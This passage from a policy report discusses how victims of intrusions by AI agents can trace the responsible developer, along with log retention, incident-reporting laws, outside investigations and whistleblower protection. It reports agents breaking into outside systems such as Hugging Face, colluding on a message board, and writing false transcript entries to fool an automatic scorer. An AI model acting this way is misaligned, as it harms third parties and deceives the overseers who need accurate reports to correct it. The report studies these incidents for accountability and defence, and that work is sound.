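A target that finds no label could still ask developers whether one of their agents was responsible. A lookup service for this could work as follows, using the invented hotel whose booking system a travel agency's agent entered:

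1. The hotel's security firm collects indicators, such as network addresses, times and fingerprints of stolen credentials.
2. It sends them to a clearing house, which checks that the hotel controls the affected system, for example by asking it to put a code on its website.
3. The clearing house forwards the indicators to participating developers.
4. Each developer searches its recent transcripts and answers "match", "no match" or "unable to search".
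5. A developer with a match saves the transcript, pauses the run if it is still going, and contacts the travel agency.

The third possible answer matters because a developer that has deleted its records cannot honestly say that its agents were not involved.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file or text. The same text always gives the same code, so the hotel can ask about a stolen credential without sending it. This is safe for a long random token but not for a weak password, because the recipient could calculate the codes of common passwords until one matched.

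| Indicator | What the developer compares it with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the hotel's system | Commands that name the agent's target | Other agents visit the hotel's site for ordinary reasons |
| Address the attack came from | Records of where the customer's software contacts the model | The agent may have used another machine |
| Fingerprint of a credential | Credentials in the transcript | Two intruders may have found the same credential, or the agent may have scrambled it |
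| File hash | Files whose full contents appear in the transcript | Changing one character changes the hash |
| Times | Timestamps on tool calls | Clocks on different machines may disagree |

Indicators work best together. Suppose a developer's agents make a billion tool calls a day. A ten-minute window would contain about 7 million of them. Perhaps 50 of those name the hotel's website, mostly to compare prices, and one contains the password that the intruder used, which identifies the run.

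Hugging Face could have submitted a query on 13 July, when it cut off the agents. Its own web address would have been a poor indicator, because huge numbers of programs download models from the site. The stolen credentials would have been much better, and were part of the evidence that eventually connected the two companies' investigations. If OpenAI had found a match within a day, it would have identified its agents on 14 July instead of 20 July, possibly in time to prevent their later attack on its own infrastructure. The intrusion at Hugging Face was already over, so the search would have sped up attribution but not detection. It would not have helped Anthropic's victims who had noticed no intrusion, because they would have had no reason to submit a query.

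### Old records, false queries and open models

A developer can search only the logs it has kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation needs them. They also suggest longer storage for riskier work, such as tasks in which an agent can spend a user's money.

EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months in some cases, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that this may be too short for an attack that builds gradually. The law also does not specify exactly which details of an agent's tool calls the logs must contain. The EU has postponed these rules, along with its other requirements for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

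A developer could delete the full text after 30 days but keep a small index of the systems its agents contacted, with the time and account for each contact. At 50 bytes per entry, a billion tool calls a day would need about 18 terabytes of storage a year, which is cheap for a large AI company. The developer could use the index to find the right customer even after deleting the transcript, but not to see what the agent had done. The index would also be sensitive, and customers who had asked the developer to store nothing would have good reason to object.

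The queries could leak secrets. A company might ask whether any agent had visited a rival's website, or a criminal might pose as a victim to find out whether investigators had noticed an attack. Checking that the requester controls the system they ask about would stop the simplest abuses. The developer could also withhold its customer's name from the target and give it only to the authorities. Pustozerova and colleagues report that experts worry attackers could target the reporting infrastructure, and a clearing house with records of recent break-ins would be attractive to them.

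Some matches will be wrong. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of reporting a false match, there is about a 10% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Before anyone has checked the match, a short pause may be justified, but closing the customer's account or publicly accusing them is not.

If someone ran a downloadable model on their own hardware, the model's developer would have no transcript to search. A search that finds no match would still help narrow down where the model ran. Suppose 70 of 100 agent attacks use models hosted by participating developers, and the search finds 63 of them. Of the 37 attacks without a match, 30, or about 81%, used a model that no participating developer hosted. The target should then turn to the company renting out the server, which may know who its customer is regardless of the model.

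### Whom to call

In 2026, a target could usually find an email address for an organisation's security team. Hugging Face included one in its July disclosure, and many websites publish one in a standard file called security.txt. But email is of limited use in an emergency because a message can sit unread, as OpenAI's message to Services Australia did.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public card for each automated program that could list the program's purpose, its network addresses and its operator's contact details. A website that received a signed request could look up the card and write to the operator. This would speed up notification, but the contact field is optional and the draft does not require anyone to answer.

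Cloud hosts have abuse desks for reports about their customers' servers. Reporting to them can speed up notification even when nobody knows which model is involved. The host can suspend the server, but it should first save a copy of the disk, because the agent's logs may be on it. The customer may be another victim, as in the Modal case.

Developers can stop a hosted agent by cutting off its access to the model, but programs the agent has already started may keep running. The developer, the deployer and sometimes a cloud host would have to act together to stop everything.

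After the Hugging Face attack, companies made broader promises to cooperate. On 28 July, Broderick (2026) reported in *Tech giants have announced a new AI safety initiative* that large technology companies were working on a plan for AI security. A month later, more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for joint defence against AI-related cyber threats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026). It is unclear whether either effort has produced an emergency line that victims can ring.

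OpenAI already has much of what a phone line for urgent outside reports would need, because the staff its monitors page at any hour could also answer those calls. They would need authority to pause a run before establishing who was at fault, and a quick way to check that the caller really represented the target.

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes a new hotline that takes the more unusual approach of encouraging agents to report one another. The July attack gives some reason to doubt that this would work, because most of the agents active on the message board joined in. But hundreds of agents were involved, so one early report might have been enough if someone had read it.

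### Access to models for analysing an attack

A target may need an AI model to make sense of thousands of log entries. With a model's help, the target can recognize sooner from the pattern of commands that the intruder is an agent, and can more easily find indicators to look up. In July, safety filters on commercial models blocked this work at Hugging Face, which had to use a downloadable model instead.

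Defenders now have two main ways to get access to a capable model. The first is through an AI company's defence programme. Eatransform's *OpenAI・Anthropic・Google・Microsoftなど100社超、「暴走AI」への官民防衛を共同呼びかけ* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's Mythos and Microsoft's Perception as programmes that use advanced models for defence. These programmes help in an emergency only if the defender already has access or can get it within hours.

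A developer could not practically vet every hospital and hotel in advance, but it could approve the security firms they call after a break-in. If 500 firms each served 200 clients, checking those 500 would cover 100,000 organisations. The developer could also monitor the firms' use of the less restricted model, since a criminal who got into one of their accounts would gain the same access.

The second route, which SANS Internet Storm Center recommends, is to prepare a downloadable model before an attack, but cost is a problem for small organisations. Under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model than GLM-5.2 would be good enough, and another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers, could run GLM-5.2. Neither offered test results, and a small hotel would still need someone who knew how to use the model.

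Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI in July for $100 million of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked it to release details of the attack for others in the industry to study. Shared computing power would help organisations that cannot afford to run a large model, and the attack details would let them test in advance whether their chosen model could analyse a real intrusion.

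## Reporting duties and shared warnings

A phone line for urgent reports helps only if someone who knows about an intrusion decides to call. In 2026 that decision sometimes took weeks or months, as with Google's break-ins and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents to a regulator, but none of the main AI laws requires a developer to tell an outsider that its agent has entered their server.

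### Why a party that knows may keep quiet

A developer that reports a break-in gives the target evidence for a lawsuit. The target has a similar worry because its customers may sue over lost data. Lawyers on either side may advise saying nothing until the facts are clear.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. No law required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face attack, as Platformer noted. It has since faced an investigation by California's attorney general, according to Mission Local, and letters from two US senators, one with 16 questions, according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Some of this scrutiny would have come anyway, because Hugging Face had already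 made the attack public. A company whose agents misbehave only on its own systems is under no such pressure to disclose it. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that OpenAI's internal failures became known only because its agents hacked an outsider.

Uncertainty about the model's motive is another reason to wait. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains that a harmful act does not prove that a model is misaligned, since the model may have had an innocent reason, so the developer has to investigate further. It makes sense to delay a public verdict on the model until then, but the developer can call the target sooner, because the target needs times, addresses and account names and can do without the agent's motive. Anthropic told its targets within three days of finding the first three incidents and revised its view of the models' behaviour weeks later.

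Sometimes nobody at a company is responsible for reporting an agent's misbehavior, which may be why OpenAI's leaders did not hear about the agents' message board for weeks. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, suggest that Congress ask every developer what rules it has for reporting such cases to its leaders and to the people affected. They also suggest that Congress ask how many times the developer's agents crossed a boundary in the past year, and how many of those cases it disclosed to anyone.

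### What the main laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, so it probably binds few companies so far. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. Companies report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it.

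California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Both apply to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena note that all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds, which in plainer words are:

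1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

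There is no federal equivalent. Other laws place reporting duties on the victim of a break-in, whoever or whatever carried it out. The table includes three: the EU's data-protection law (GDPR), its cybersecurity directive (NIS2) and California's data-breach law.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Trigger | Must the harmed party be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National regulator | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | No |
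| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office; sometimes national regulators | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | A serious incident; the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches (5 days) | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | One of the four kinds above | No |
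| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | The state's new digital office | 72 hours; 24 hours on the same terms as California | The same four kinds | No |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Data-protection authority | 72 hours | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | People whose data leaked, if the risk to them is high |
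| NIS2 | Larger organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health | National cybersecurity authority | First warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 | A significant incident | Users of the service, where appropriate |
| California data-breach law | Businesses holding residents' personal data | The residents; the attorney general if over 500 are affected | 30 days for residents | An outsider obtains unencrypted personal data | Yes, the residents |

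### Testing the rules on a late discovery

Suppose an agent enters a hotel's booking server on 1 March during a test of an unreleased model. It copies some guests' details and leaves, and nobody is hurt. The developer finds the transcript on 1 June.

SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report. The first three kinds of incident need serious actual harm, and the agent did not deceive its developer. Mission Local reports that the official in charge, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that even the much larger Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

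That decision is open to argument. In July, Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions of the fourth kind. One was arguably met, because the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and the hardest condition to show was that the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. After Snow spoke, outside investigators reported that some agents had put false entries in their transcripts to fool an automatic scorer. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but the question of catastrophic risk remains. The duty to report therefore depended on facts that emerged only from a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce such facts, so a law should not require them beforehand.

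A qualifying report would not help the hotel much either. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer could meet these requirements without naming the hotel.

New York's law would lead to the same result once it takes effect, because it has the same four triggers. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that discovers an incident three months late can therefore still report on time. The same is true in California, where the statute counts the 15 days from discovery, although the California State Assembly analysis of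 SB 53 describes them as running from the incident.

The EU's rules are less clear. Article 73 would not apply, because the model was not part of a high-risk system. Under the code of practice, the developer might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but a few copied guest records may not be serious enough. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption might not hold here, because the code covers risk management throughout a model's life and the model might already be on sale by June. A cautious developer would report to the AI Office, but one that wanted to stay silent could argue that it had no duty to report.

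The laws for victims would not require the hotel to do anything until it knew about the breach. If the developer called on 3 June, a hotel in the EU would have until 6 June, 97 days after the agent entered, to tell its data-protection authority. Without that call, the hotel's guests might never find out. The hotel's legal duties thus depend on a warning that no AI law in the table requires the developer to give.

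Australia's government began planning tougher rules for AI after the Medicare breach, Information Age reported in November 2026. OpenAI had known of the intrusion for weeks before Services Australia did. A deadline for telling the target would address that delay, but a stricter duty to report to OpenAI's home regulator would not.

### Wider duties and their side effects

OpenAI itself has asked California for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers be required to monitor models in training and tests for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The hotel case fits that description. Monitoring might cut the three months to hours, but someone would still have to notify the hotel.

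Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event, a sign of dangerous hacking ability or a security failure. Regulators could receive more reports than they can handle. California has not decided how to sort the ones it gets, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

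The number of reports would depend on what developers had to report. If they had to report every alarm from their monitors, regulators would receive mostly false alarms. If they had to report only confirmed cases of an agent entering an outsider's system, Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts would have produced four reports. Developers together have disclosed perhaps a few dozen such cases in 2026. A small office could read that many reports, although the number would grow if monitoring improved or agents became more common.

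Disclosure can also help attackers. If the developer announced that its agent had guessed the hotel's password, other intruders might try that password before the hotel changed it. Developers can avoid this by telling the target first and publishing the details later. California and New York also exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but other developers cannot learn from reports they never see. California will publish only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and the first is not due until 2027. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies sooner.

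The most difficult objection is that penalties may discourage developers from looking. Suppose a hidden break-in has a 5% chance of coming out without the developer's help, and would then cost the developer $20 million. Not looking then has an expected cost of $1 million. If finding and reporting the break-in would cost $3 million, a developer that cared only about money would not search its old transcripts. Doubling all the penalties would widen the gap, because the expected cost of not looking would rise to $2 million and the cost of finding and reporting would rise to $6 million. A regulator could instead cut the cost of a self-reported break-in to $500,000, which would make looking cheaper than not looking.

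Some regulators in other industries are lenient towards those who report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation.

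Giving companies credit for finding problems themselves works best if they also have a minimum duty to search. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. They also suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove identifying details. That would suit a regulator looking for trends, but a hotel whose accounts an agent had used would need to know exactly which ones.

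### What voluntary channels have shared

Sector information-sharing centres (ISACs) warn their members about attacks on similar organisations. They typically share network addresses, malware fingerprints and news of software flaws. MS-ISAC serves American state and local governments, and California now pays for its public bodies to join, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A city that spotted an agent on its server could warn other cities through MS-ISAC, but the warning might never reach the developer because AI companies don't normally belong to a centre for local governments. Covino and colleagues propose a separate exchange in which the main model and cloud companies would work together to find and stop hostile agents.

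The Frontier Model Forum brings together companies that develop the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have shared. The events of July 2026 are not encouraging. Several members were running tests with the same contractor, yet it was OpenAI's public announcement that prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts.

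Public incident databases mostly collect what is already in the news. The OECD's monitor published an AI-written summary of the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), dated 10 August, but both companies had announced them in July. Such entries help people count and compare incidents, but they come too late to warn a target. The AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC collection also accept reports from the public, and the AI Incident Database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI still has no widely used system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries study routinely.

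Members of the public can also use California's official portal, so a target could report an intrusion there itself. The same narrow definition of an incident would apply to its report as to the developer's.

Researchers working from public evidence have shared more new information. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collected the 698 cases from X, made hundreds of users' complaints searchable as a group. The Nightingale collective discovered agents on a German wiki, which prompted Wikimedia to search its own records. Specialists interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues considered two signs especially useful: an agent doing far more than its task requires, and an agent applying great technical skill to a trivial goal. An agent that expertly broke into a system to fetch a dishwasher manual would show both. Bollinger and colleagues concede that public evidence alone cannot reveal a loss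 of control in real time or with high confidence, and they recommend an international monitoring body with long-term funding from outside the industry.

### Investigators from outside

A developer's report describes what the developer looked for. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review the investigation of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers should establish which models and safeguards were involved and whether the agents deceived people, worked together, or would have gone further in other circumstances. They should also find out which parts of the training encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause.

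To do this, the researchers would need full transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and search the training data. Ideally, they could also see how a model behaves after training without some of that data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts.

The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not examine the company's response, which matters most for learning why OpenAI noticed so late.

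Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may give it confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes no findings, so it is too early to say whether the wider access made a difference.

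Outsiders can also test a developer's monitoring before anything goes wrong. METR lists two such three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, and both revealed new weaknesses. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR argues that every developer should let outsiders regularly assess the risks of its internal AI use.

All this work has depended on the companies' consent. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, therefore call for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Compulsory investigations would take engineers away from repairs, and a company that expected one might write less down. A rule on how long developers must keep transcripts would limit that problem.

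### Protecting staff who raise concerns

Staff often know first, as the OpenAI employees who saw the message board did. SB 53 requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with regular updates on the company's response. It also forbids retaliation against those employees for reporting certain dangers to the authorities.

The protection has gaps. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law now mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the hotel break-in while fixing a storage fault might not qualify, although California's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking could still apply. The penalty for retaliation is also small for a large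 developer, a category that starts at $500 million in yearly revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the penalty at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported. The company said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

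The authorities may be able to do little even if an employee reaches them. LawAI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken a law. In the hotel case, the developer would probably not have broken SB 53 by keeping quiet.
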